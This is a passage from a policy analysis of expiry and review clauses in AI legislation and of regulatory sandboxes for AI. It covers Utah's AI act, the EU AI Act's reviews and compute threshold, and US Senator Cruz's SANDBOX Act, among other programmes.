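In March 2025 the legislature extended the act to 1 July 2027. The disclosure duty had been in force for less than 11 months and the new office had been open for about eight, hardly enough time to measure any effect on consumers. The case for extension seems to have been based mainly on the office's work, including a study of mental health chatbots that helped shape a separate law passed in the same session.

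Lawmakers also narrowed the disclosure duty. Most businesses now have to disclose the use of AI only when a customer clearly asks, while licensed professionals have a stricter duty in high-risk situations. Lawmakers did more than renew the act by default, but they could have made the same changes to a permanent law. The one-year term forced them to decide before they could learn much. The longer second term should give them better evidence, but they will need it several months before the act expires because Utah's regular session ends in early March.

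### Who decided, and why these cases give no renewal rate

A renewal rate calculated from eight famous laws would be unreliable, because people remember these laws for being contested. The set leaves out rules that legislatures renewed without discussion and rules that expired unnoticed. Australia's count of more than a thousand instruments is a much better basis for estimating the rate.

Even for a single law, the renewal rate depends on what one counts. Section 702 had eight expiry dates, and Congress extended it seven times, a rate of 88%. Four of those extensions lasted only weeks or months, which leaves three longer renewals. Treating the whole law as one case gives one lapse. The Patriot Act is just as hard to classify, because most of its temporary powers became permanent while three others ended.

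The cases are better evidence of who controls the outcome. Coburn and Paul could each hold up a law that nearly everyone else supported. House leaders let the weapons ban expire by keeping its renewal off the agenda, and a president's threat stopped the 2020 surveillance bill. None of them had to persuade a majority that the law was bad. Of these lapses, only the one in 1999 came close to reflecting a shared judgment that the law had failed.

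The demands people make at a deadline don't always concern the expiring law. Reformers used the 2015 deadline to end the bulk collection of phone records, and the European Parliament used a lapse to protect encrypted messages, but Coburn's objection to licensing insurance agents had nothing to do with terrorism insurance.

Evaluations influenced the terms of renewal more than whether renewal happened. The Treasury's assessment led to higher insurance thresholds, and reports of FBI misuse led to tighter search rules. But the 2004 weapons study did not resolve the disagreement between the chambers, and strong support from experts has not secured a long renewal of the cybersecurity law. Evidence could help legislators who already wanted a deal to improve it, but those who preferred to let a law lapse did not have to respond to the evidence.

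## Writing expiry and review clauses

Senators Coburn and Paul could each hold up the renewal of a popular law because the law had an end date and nothing guaranteed a vote on renewing it. The drafters of a temporary law can influence how much future legislators will know when it expires, how renewal will come to a vote, and what the public will lose if those legislators can't agree.

### What should expire

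An expiry date can apply to a whole law, a single duty, a threshold, or an agency's power to make new rules. A clause that ends the whole law is the easiest to write and offers opponents the most, but it puts undisputed parts at risk. If an AI law protects whistleblowers and also requires safety tests, the protection could lapse because a dispute over the tests blocked renewal. Putting an expiry date on the testing duty alone avoids this, but people who care only about whistleblowers then have no reason to help renew that duty.

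Thresholds go out of date fastest, but they are the worst part of a rule to let lapse, because a duty without its threshold may cover every developer or none. A safer clause requires regular updates and keeps the old figure in force until a new one replaces it.

Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, point out that Congress often gives an agency broad authority to deal with one problem, and the agency uses it decades later on another that Congress never considered. Their examples are the Environmental Protection Agency's attempt to regulate climate change and the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to regulate the internet. To address this, they want Congress to reauthorize the statutes that grant this authority regularly, with expiry dates where necessary. They reject a single expiry date for all agencies as "bold, yet foolish", because Congress could not handle the workload.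 Instead, the committees that oversee each agency would choose its term and stagger the deadlines.

Adler and Walker illustrate their proposal with the Clean Air Act, whose authorization expired in 1998 with little practical effect. Under their proposal, the Environmental Protection Agency could no longer write new regulations, issue new permits or perhaps begin new enforcement cases after such an expiry. Its existing regulations would stay valid, and states and citizens could still enforce them. Companies that wanted permits and environmental groups that wanted new rules would both press Congress to act.

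Letting an agency's rulemaking power expire would work less well for an AI regulator. Air pollution rules can stay useful for years without amendment, but an AI rule may need a new definition within months. If the agency can no longer write rules, the old ones remain binding as they become less suitable. A drafter who wants to limit an AI agency could let its power to create new kinds of duty expire but allow it to keep updating existing ones.

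A gentler option is to set an expiry date for the agency's authorization to receive money. Congress routinely ignores such dates, so Adler and Walker suggest barring agencies from spending money on programmes whose authorization has expired.

### How long the term should be

AI can change a lot within a short legislative term. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

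The table compares three terms with that pace. It assumes that firms need six months to start complying properly and that legislators need an evaluation 12 months before expiry.

| Term | Evidence available to evaluators | Renewals needed to last ten years | 13-month periods in one term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 6 months | 4 | 1.8 |
| Five years | 42 months | 1 | 4.6 |
| Ten years | 102 months | 0 | 9.2 |

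A two-year law that began in October 2025 would have needed an evaluation by October 2026, a month before the 41.3% score. The evaluators would have had half a year of data, mostly about weaker systems. With a ten-year term, the evaluation would not be due until 2034. Five years is a reasonable compromise for many duties, but far too long for a technical threshold.

The index measures how much paid work AI agents can complete, not how dangerous they are, and a higher score does not make every AI rule obsolete. A duty to report serious accidents is probably as useful when agents complete 41% of projects as when they complete 2.5%, but a definition of which models are powerful enough to regulate may become outdated. This is a good reason to let the duty run for many years before it expires and to update the definition every year.

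The law could instead expire upon a finding, for example that reports have not helped anyone prevent an accident. This ties expiry to the law's purpose, but somebody has to make the finding. A benchmark score looks more objective, but developers can train models to do well on a particular test, and its makers may stop running it. A conditional sunset therefore needs a named evaluator and a fixed date by which the legislature must decide whether to keep the law, even if there has been no finding.

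In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends setting the review criteria in advance and supporting the institutions that will apply them. Without clear criteria, companies cannot tell how likely a law is to survive or how much to spend on complying. Frazier suggests that university centres for AI law could act as independent evaluators. They would need money that does not come from the regulated firms, as well as access to agency records.

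The term should run from the day a duty starts to apply, because a delayed start otherwise shortens the trial. Frazier also proposes "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the regulator shows that it can enforce it. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed their enforcement. Without a latest start date, a government that dislikes a law could use a sunrise clause to block it indefinitely by not hiring staff.

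### Who may renew, and by what vote

Renewal by an ordinary vote of the legislature has the most democratic authority but also the most opportunities to fail. If a minister can renew the law alone, it is unlikely to lapse by accident but also unlikely to be seriously reviewed. Australia's maritime code, which a minister reissued unchanged nine days before it expired, is an example of this failure to review.

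Adler and Walker would keep the decision in Congress but speed it up. A renewal bill could get a guaranteed place on the calendar and limited debate, and could pass the Senate without 60 votes. They also suggest banning amendments, as Congress has done for some trade agreements. A guaranteed vote would have removed much of Coburn's and Paul's power to block renewal.

A complete ban on amendments goes too far, because legislators often improve a law when they renew it. In 2015, when Congress renewed the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, it also required the bank to hold larger reserves and appoint a chief risk officer. Allowing only amendments on the same subject would permit such improvements and exclude most unrelated demands.

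Critics of regular reauthorization object that Congress lacks the expertise and the time. Adler and Walker reply that Congress could hire more staff, and that agencies already help to draft bills. They find the objection about time more persuasive, which is partly why they want faster procedures and staggered deadlines. Each chamber can change its own rules, however, so those procedures work only if legislators are willing to follow them.

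The EU makes renewal the default. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission's main powers to amend parts of the AI Act last for five years from 1 August 2024, then continue for another five unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the end. Deadlock cannot end the powers by accident, and either institution can revoke them alone at any time. The weakness is that nobody has to vote for an extension, so the powers are normally renewed by default. Congress probably could not copy this, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber may not cancel a power granted by statute.

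### What applies afterwards

Adler and Walker recommend a fallback law that avoids catastrophe but is bad enough for groups on both sides that they push for renewal. The US Food and Drug Administration's drug company fee programme, which expires every five years, comes close to this. The fees pay for staff who review new medicines. Before the 1997 renewal, Congress's audit office estimated that the agency would lose about 700 full-time posts if the programme lapsed. Drug companies would have faced slower approvals, so they had reason to support the fees, and Congress has kept renewing the programme.

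The Export-Import Bank had a milder fallback. When its authority lapsed for five months in 2015, it could not take on new business but could still manage its existing loans. A harsher fallback might not have ended the lapse sooner, because the bank had determined opponents who wanted it closed. The cybersecurity law lapsed twice despite wide support. The public should not have to depend on a painful fallback to make legislators agree.

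The drafter also has to say what survives the expiry date:

- If the agency keeps the data it has collected, later legislators can still learn from them. Firms that reported in confidence need that confidentiality to survive too. Deletion makes more sense for surveillance records, which can harm people as long as they exist.
- If pending cases continue, a firm cannot escape a penalty by delaying until the law ends. But a generous exception can weaken the deadline, as it did when existing court orders let surveillance continue after Section 702 expired.
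- Staff may start leaving a year before the date if their jobs depend on renewal. Funding their posts for some months afterwards makes it possible to restart the programme, at the cost of paying people who may have little to do.

### Notice, exemptions and postponements

Firms need early notice that a rule may expire so they can plan, but an early evaluation may be out of date by the time legislators vote. The EU requires a report on the Commission's delegated powers at least nine months before each initial five-year period ends. Australia lists expiring rules up to 18 months ahead. For AI, 12 months' notice with a short update before the vote seems a fair balance. The notice should also allow for the legislative calendar, because a law may expire months after the session ends, as Utah's will.

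If officials can exempt rules from expiry by regulation, the largest rules may escape, as they did in Australia. Naming every exemption in the statute makes that harder, because adding one then takes a new law. Allowing one postponement of limited length, with published reasons, protects needed rules that a government shutdown or an election could otherwise end. Without a limit, the legislature can drift into a series of extensions lasting weeks, during which people can't plan and the rules go unreviewed. No clause can stop a later legislature from passing another extension, so the limit mainly binds ministers and agencies.

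### The AI Act's reviews

A review clause keeps a rule from lapsing by accident, but somebody still has to act on the findings. Results in the United States have varied widely. Frazier cites reviews of more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 that led to few changes, and a later study in which agencies revised, clarified or removed text after 90% of reviews. The 90% figure includes small clarifications, and agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to amend, so it doesn't show that nine rules in ten were bad.

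The EU AI Act relies on reviews and has no general expiry date. The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the main duties, all of which fall on the Commission itself:

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | The lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | The broad high-risk areas, transparency duties, supervision and progress on energy-efficiency standards |
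| 2 August 2028 | The powers and resources of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole act |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", but Parliament and the Council do not have to adopt them.

The first annual review of the EU's AI Act came almost 22 months after the act entered into force. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May 2026, draws on consultations with member states and 547 responses from companies, civil society groups and others. It also covers 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from news reports, so the newest were about a year old when the report appeared.

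Most member states that took part saw no need for changes, largely because the rules were too new to judge. The Commission reported that many respondents found the lists adequate, but it counted those who had not answered the question as satisfied, so the reported support is a poor guide to opinion. The Commission proposed no immediate change to the high-risk list and marked several subjects for monitoring, including chatbots that offer mental health support.

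The review did find one gap. The act banned AI that manipulates people into harmful behaviour, but not AI that makes images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. Seven weeks later the Digital Omnibus added bans on both, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

The report probably did not cause this change. The Commission had proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament approved the final text less than four weeks after the report came out. The new law's preamble mentions the duty to keep the bans under review but not the report, and gives the spread of such systems as the reason for the change. There is therefore no clear case yet of a review changing a rule, although this rule did change in the direction that a review suggested.

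The omnibus also delayed the high-risk rules without moving the review dates. The 2028 review would have covered two years of experience with the main list of high-risk uses, but will now cover only eight months. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will begin on the day the review is due. A drafter can avoid this by setting each review a fixed number of months after the duty starts.

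### Updating the definition of a powerful model

The AI Act gives the Commission a quicker way to change the threshold for the act's strictest category of general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, but the developer can rebut that presumption. Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

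The European Commission's *Article 51* page describes the Commission's power to amend this threshold by a delegated act, which it adopts under authority from Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The omnibus, by comparison, took nearly eight months from proposal to adoption. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the strictest category if its capabilities or impact justify it.

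The act tells the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July 2026.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models a rule covers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by an American think tank, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI in May 2026 of three models above 10²⁶ operations and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would have removed most of them from the automatic category. But better training methods can make a smaller model dangerous, so raising the threshold is not always the right update.

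California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers. The department must consider technical developments, other governments' thresholds and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so this process has not yet changed a rule.

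The California department has an annual deadline, but it can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature has to make. Under an earlier draft of SB 53, the attorney general would have reported to the legislature if smaller developers posed a catastrophic risk, but applying the duties to those developers would still have required a new law. The EU has the power to make the change itself but no deadline for doing so. An agency could be given both the power and a deadline, and the legislature could keep the right to overrule it by passing a law.

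A law can also set a threshold that updates automatically. Kysar has proposed "dynamic legislation", which changes without a further vote, as an alternative to temporary laws. An AI law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest one. The threshold would keep up with the industry, but a model that was as dangerous as before could drop out of the law because a competitor had built a larger one.

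### Rules that need less updating

Some rules would need fewer updates if they described the result lawmakers want instead of a particular technology. Frazier cites an American rule that requires drivers of stopped lorries to put warning triangles on the road. A driverless lorry has nobody to do this. A duty to make a stopped lorry visible would have allowed warning lights without an amendment.

This approach is called technology-neutral drafting. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) traces it in EU law to telecommunications, where broad rules largely adapted to new kinds of network. The drawback is less legal certainty. A company knows whether it has put out a triangle, but may not know whether a regulator will consider its lights visible enough. Agencies, courts and standards bodies then decide much of what the law means.

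AI is also hard to regulate by purpose, because the same general-purpose model can write advertisements, tutor children or help with a cyberattack, and its developer may not foresee every use. Ojanen concludes from nine policy documents, including the AI Act, that the act became more durable when lawmakers departed from technological neutrality and added rules for general-purpose models. That is a judgment about the text, since many of the act's duties had not begun to apply. But it suggests that lawmakers would be sensible to define harms broadly, so that the duty lasts, and to define the covered models precisely in a part of the law that officials can update.

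### A specimen clause for incident reports

A duty to report serious incidents places a fairly small burden on a large AI developer, and without it the first signs of a major danger could go unreported. The clause below therefore makes that duty permanent. Only the wider reporting duty expires, along with a legal protection that developers would want to keep.

| Part | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
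| Duty | A developer must report a serious incident involving a covered model within 15 days of learning of it, or within 24 hours if anyone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. | California and Illinois use the same limits, according to CSIS, so firms can follow one procedure. |
| Meaning of "serious" | An incident is serious if it causes, or nearly causes, death, major damage or loss of control over a model. | The definition does not depend on how the model works, so it should need few updates. |
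| Covered models | The agency must decide every year whether to change the definition of a covered model, and publish its reasons. The old definition applies until a new one takes effect. | The definition will age faster than the duty, and a late update leaves no gap. |
| Expiry | The 15-day duty ends five years after it starts to apply, unless the legislature renews it. The 24-hour duty has no end date. | Evaluators get about three and a half years of evidence, and urgent warnings continue if renewal fails. |
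| Legal protection | Nobody may use a report as evidence against the developer in a private lawsuit. For reports made after the 15-day duty ends, this protection ends too. | Developers have a reason to support renewal, because urgent reports would remain compulsory without the protection. |
| Evaluation | Twelve months before the end date, a funded independent evaluator must publish what reporting cost, which reports led to a repair or warning, and which known incidents firms failed to report. | Checking against news, user complaints and outside research shows whether a lack of reports means a lack of incidents. |
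| Vote | Each chamber must vote on renewal at least three months before the end date. A simple majority is enough, and amendments must concern incident reporting. | Leaders cannot ignore the deadline, and members can improve the duty but not attach unrelated demands. |
| After expiry | The agency keeps earlier reports confidential and completes cases about earlier incidents. It keeps its reporting staff for 12 months. | Firms cannot escape by waiting, and the legislature can restore the duty without starting again. |
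| Postponement | If the evaluation is late, the end date moves back by the same time, up to six months. No official may postpone it further or exempt a developer. | Legislators get time to read the evidence, but a government cannot keep the duty alive indefinitely by delaying the evaluation. |

Losing legal protection is the riskiest part of expiry, because developers might write urgent reports so cautiously that the agency learns little from them. If that seems likely, the protection should be permanent, even though developers would then have less reason to support renewal.

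## How to set up a regulatory sandbox for AI

The designer of a regulatory sandbox must decide who may take part, what relief they get, who can stop a test and how the results reach the people who write the rules. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority settled these questions for financial firms in 2016, and later designs are mostly variations on its approach.

### The UK model

Suppose a start-up has built a chatbot that advises people on their debts. Debt advice is a regulated activity in the UK, so the firm might spend months getting the authorisation it needs before learning whether anyone wants the product. Under the 2016 design, it could apply to the sandbox first. The authority asked whether the product belonged in the UK financial market, was genuinely new and would benefit consumers, and whether the firm needed the sandbox and was ready to start testing.

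The firm and the authority then agreed a test plan that covered the length of the test, the number of customers, the measures of success and the safeguards. The authority could offer several kinds of help:

- Restricted authorisation let a new firm carry on a regulated activity only for the test.
- Individual guidance told the firm how the authority read a rule. A firm that followed the guidance could rely on it.
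- A waiver changed or removed one of the authority's own rules. The authority could grant one only if the rule was unduly burdensome or would miss its purpose in that case, and if the change would not harm the authority's objectives.
- A "no enforcement action" letter promised that the authority would not discipline the firm over unexpected problems, as long as the firm was open, kept to the plan and treated customers fairly.

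The authority could not waive an Act of Parliament, and its letters did not reduce what a firm owed its customers. Tests usually lasted up to six months. The firm reported during the test and submitted a final report, which the authority reviewed before the firm decided whether to launch. A firm with restricted authorisation had to meet the full requirements before it could sell to everyone.

### Adapting the procedure to AI

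A firm applying to the sandbox should name the rule that stands in its way. In *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act*, Nabil (2025) recommends granting relief only where a particular rule materially hinders testing or deployment. He also wants regulators to publish their selection criteria so that well-connected firms have no advantage. Nabil works for the research arm of a group that campaigns for lower taxes, so these recommendations don't reflect a general preference for more regulation.

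The test plan needs more detail for AI than for most financial products because developers often update a model while people are using it. If the plan doesn't identify the version and specify which changes need new approval, the authority may end up supervising a system it never approved. The plan should also define failure before the test begins, since a firm with a product to launch will be tempted to choose a lenient definition afterwards.

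Capping the number of users protects the public but limits what anyone can learn. If 500 people use the debt chatbot and none suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 0.6% (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of users). Among a million customers, that would be 6,000 people. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take about 30,000 users without a single case. A small sandbox can therefore reveal common faults and show whether a rule is workable, but it cannot show that a product is free of rare dangers. A sensible compromise is to raise the cap in stages, with a check before each increase.

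Most financial sandboxes limit tests to between six months and two years, according to the law professor Hilary Allen. Nabil cites this finding and recommends one to two years for AI. The firm should give the authority access to its logs throughout the test, because the firm's summaries may leave out failures it did not notice. It should report serious incidents within days, and the authority needs the power to suspend a test at once. If a test ends early, someone has to look after the people who were relying on the product, such as debtors halfway through a repayment plan.

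The exit report should record what the firm tested, who was harmed, and whether the waived rule had been protecting anyone. The rulemaker should then have a fixed time, perhaps six months, to publish a decision to keep, amend or repeal the rule for all firms. Otherwise the report may go unused, like an evaluation that a review clause requires but no legislature debates, and the firm will have gained an advantage over its competitors without the public learning anything.

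### What an EU participant gets

Under Articles 57 to 61 of the EU AI Act, a firm can develop and test a system for a limited time before putting it on the market, following a plan agreed with a national authority. The authority should answer an application within three months. Small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The length of stay must suit the size and complexity of the project, and the authority may extend it; the Act sets no maximum.

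The main relief is protection from fines. Authorities cannot fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For most breaches, fines can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The protection covers other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance.

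Participants remain liable for any damage their experiment causes to other people. If a company tests software that ranks job applicants and the software unlawfully marks down older candidates, the company may avoid an AI Act fine, but a rejected candidate can still sue under discrimination law. The authority can also suspend the test, temporarily or permanently, if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk.

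Buscemi and colleagues describe temporary exemptions from duties such as documentation, but the five articles give authorities no general power to waive the Act's requirements. A sandbox will therefore probably not cancel a firm's obligations. The articles require authorities to use the discretion they have under existing law in a way that supports innovation.

Article 59 contains one real exemption, which lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are developing a system in the public interest in a field such as health, transport safety or the environment. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate protected environment, and delete them at the end. The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data are used.

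Article 60 lets firms test certain high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox. The firm submits a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and registers the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must be able to withdraw at any time, and someone must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent, although Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement tests that could not be carried out if consent had to be sought.

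Real-world tests inside a sandbox generally follow the same conditions, but Article 76 lets the authority relax two of them: the time limit and the specific requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The authority must still agree suitable safeguards with the firm. Relaxing the time limit is easy to justify for a slow medical study, but it is harder to think of a good reason to relax the protection requirement.

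At the end, the authority writes an exit report. Bodies that later check the product must take the report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. This could help a start-up more than the protection from fines, because the product may reach the market sooner. Each national authority also publishes an annual report, or at least a summary, that can recommend changes to the Act. The European Commission considers these reports "where appropriate" but has no duty to respond to their recommendations.

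### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a much stronger form of relief in September 2025. His bill, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (AGORA, 2025), would let companies ask for waivers of almost any federal agency's rules, including rules that Congress ordered the agency to write. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and does not regulate any industry, would run the programme. While a waiver lasted, no agency could punish the company for breaking the waived rule, as long as the company kept to a written agreement.

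Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that a waiver could not change a federal statute or a state law, or take away a consumer's existing right to sue. For example, the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax the rule that lenders must explain credit refusals, because some AI models are hard to interpret. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also gives rejected applicants a right to reasons, so waiving the regulation alone would leave the lender with much the same duty.

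The bill sets no maximum number of users. A company would have to say on a public website that its product was a temporary test and might not work as intended, and would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. The bill defines the "risk of economic damage" as physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. Losing savings by following bad AI advice would fall outside that definition, though the advice might still count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

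### One applicant's timeline

For example, a company that runs driverless lorries might want a waiver of the rule that drivers of stopped lorries must put out warning triangles. The Department of Transportation would be the only agency involved. The table shows the timeline if every step takes the longest time allowed, the director of the White House office approves the application as soon as the department's time runs out, and the company signs its agreement the day it arrives.

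| Time | What is due | If nobody acts | Does inaction favour the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The company files a complete application | – | – |
| Day 14 | The director sends it to the department | The department's review does not begin | No |
| Day 104, or day 134 with an extension | The department decides and lists the risks | The director presumes that the department does not object | Yes |
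| Day 179 | The director supplies the agreement, and the two-year waiver begins | The waiver cannot begin | No |
| Any time during the waiver | The director responds if the company breaks the agreement | The waiver continues until the director revokes it | Yes |
| 30 days before the first two years end | The company gives notice that it wants a renewal | The waiver ends after two years | No |
| End of years 2, 4, 6 and 8 | The director decides on renewal | Without an adverse finding, the director has to grant it | Yes |
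| End of year 10 | The last renewal ends | The rule applies again, unless somebody has changed it | No |

A waiver that ran for the full ten years would end almost ten and a half years after the company applied. The programme would close 12 years after it opened, so only companies whose waivers began in its first two years could keep them that long. Nabil mistakes these 12 years for the limit on a single waiver.

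If the department missed its deadline, the application would proceed without the department's decision. The company's agreement has to contain terms that reduce the risks listed in that decision, so without the list, the bill would not require the agreement to address any particular danger. The warning to consumers draws on the same list. The director could still insist on safeguards, but would have no expert objection or expert account of what might go wrong.

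An agency with few staff and many applications is more likely to miss the deadline. The Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, notes that to deny a waiver, an agency would have to describe the harms it feared, estimate their likelihood and explain why approving part of the request would not solve the problem. Ignoring the request would take less effort and would have the same effect as approving it.

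Renewal would be easier still. The director could refuse only if circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and not corrected the breach. The Department of Transportation would have no vote, even if its engineers had concluded from two years of data that the lorries needed brighter lights. The company would file three reports in the first two years, but the bill clearly requires only one in each later period. The bill therefore makes renewal the default. A simple fix would be to make the company apply again with evidence from the previous term.

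### Who has the last word

If the department refused, the company could appeal to the director of the White House office, who would have 60 days to decide whether the company had answered the department's concerns. Even a company that revised its application, was refused again and then won its appeal could have a signed agreement within 359 days of first applying, if it filed each document promptly. The director could also apply for a waiver that any company might later use. Kraus observes that if an agency rejected the director's application, the director would decide the office's own appeal.

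The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objects that the White House could overrule independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, argues that this would remove expertise as well as legal protection. Nabil, from the other side of politics, shares the coalition's concern. The White House office has no enforcement powers and knows less about medicines or vehicles than the agencies it would overrule, so Nabil proposes that each agency run a sandbox for its own field.

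Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, according to Hendrix and Lennett (2025) in *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*. The sponsor's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, describes the White House office as coordinating the agencies' evaluations. Companies would have to sign agreements and could still be sued for damages, but this doesn't answer the objection about who decides. Cruz's claim about following the same laws is also inaccurate for the rule that matters most to the applicant, which would be waived for it but not for its competitors.

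An agency head may be able to block the override by refusing to sign, a weakness that neither side stresses. A waiver takes effect only when the company has an agreement with both the director and the agency head, and the bill does not say what happens if the agency head refuses. The bill also does not list the director's ruling on an appeal among the decisions that courts can review, although general administrative law might allow a challenge. A better draft would let the White House office ask an agency to reconsider, with published reasons, and leave the final decision to the agency.

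### How lessons would reach Congress

Each May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal. Committees could delay a resolution to adopt the changes by at most ten legislative days, and the Senate could pass it without the usual 60 votes. Nabil considers this process too slow and political, and would have agencies revise their own rules as evidence came in. The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards considers it too fast, because temporary exemptions could become permanent after little debate.

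The contents of the list are a bigger problem than the speed of the vote on it, because they would make the sandbox a poor way to learn which rules work. The director would have to explain why every rule that an agency had waived, or refused to waive, should be amended or repealed. The message has no place for a finding that a rule was necessary. A separate annual report would describe any harm to the public, but it would not trigger a fast vote to strengthen a rule.

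### Where the bill stands

The bill is not law. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2750*, shows no action after the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on 10 September 2025, and no co-sponsors among the committee's members. PolicySoup's tracker, *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*, also lists it as referred to the committee. However, Michael Kratsios, who would have run the programme as director of the White House office, endorsed the approach at a hearing on the day Cruz introduced the bill. The law firm Akin Gump's note, *Chair Cruz Introduces "Sandbox" Bill/AI Framework*, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte was working on a House version.

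By September 2026 Cruz was also negotiating a different bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require developers of the most advanced models to design against catastrophic risks and would let the government block a release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, still opposed the sandbox bill and published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) later that month. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will die, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

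A narrower proposal has also stalled. The CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, included "AI Innovation Labs" where financial firms could test AI under relaxed rules. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) describes a letter from 78 organisations asking the Senate to remove the labs. On 15 September a Senate vote to advance the bill failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026). Much of the dispute over the bill was about cryptocurrency, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators think about AI sandboxes.

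### Utah and Texas

Two states have written AI sandboxes into law. Utah's 2024 act, which the legislature extended before its first expiry date, lets the state's AI office sign a 12-month agreement with a company and extend it once for another 12 months. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, and specify when the company must compensate users. It must also limit how the product is used, such as by restricting the number and type of users or the area where the company may offer it.

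Texas allows a longer test with broader relief. Under a law in force since January 2026, a company can test a system for up to 36 months, or longer if it shows good cause. The company needs approval from the state's technology department and any agency responsible for a rule it wants waived. During the test, the attorney general and state agencies may not punish the company for breaking a state law or regulation they have waived. They cannot waive the core bans in the state's AI act, such as the ban on systems designed to encourage self-harm.

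| Programme | Time limit | Main relief | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2016 design | Usually up to 6 months | Restricted authorisation, guidance, or waiver of the regulator's own rules | Acts of Parliament and customers' rights |
| EU AI Act | Set for each project | No fines if the firm follows its plan and the guidance | The Act's duties and liability for damage |
| SANDBOX Act (not enacted) | 2 years, renewable up to 10 | Waiver of federal agency rules | Statutes, state law and private lawsuits |
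| Utah | 12 months, extendable to 24 | Lower fines, time to correct breaches and other agreed terms | Everything the agreement does not change |
| Texas | 36 months, longer for good cause | No state punishment under waived laws | Federal law and the core bans of the state's AI act |

Utah's model is the better starting point for a product that could hurt people, because the state can reduce the penalty for breaking a rule while keeping the rule in force. Texas's model is better suited to a product that cannot comply with a rule at all. A driverless lorry, for example, cannot comply with the warning-triangle rule, and a lower fine would not make it legal. Texas also requires quarterly reports, so a company that uses the full 36 months must file about 12.

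## What regulatory sandboxes have delivered

A sandbox can help the firms that take part, protect the people who use their products and teach regulators which rules work. Researchers have mostly measured how much money the firms raise. There is much less evidence on whether sandboxes protect users or teach regulators, although learning which rules work is the best reason to run a sandbox instead of granting exemptions. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, describes a "dearth of empirical research" on the effects of sandboxes, almost ten years after the first sandbox opened.

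### Funding for financial firms

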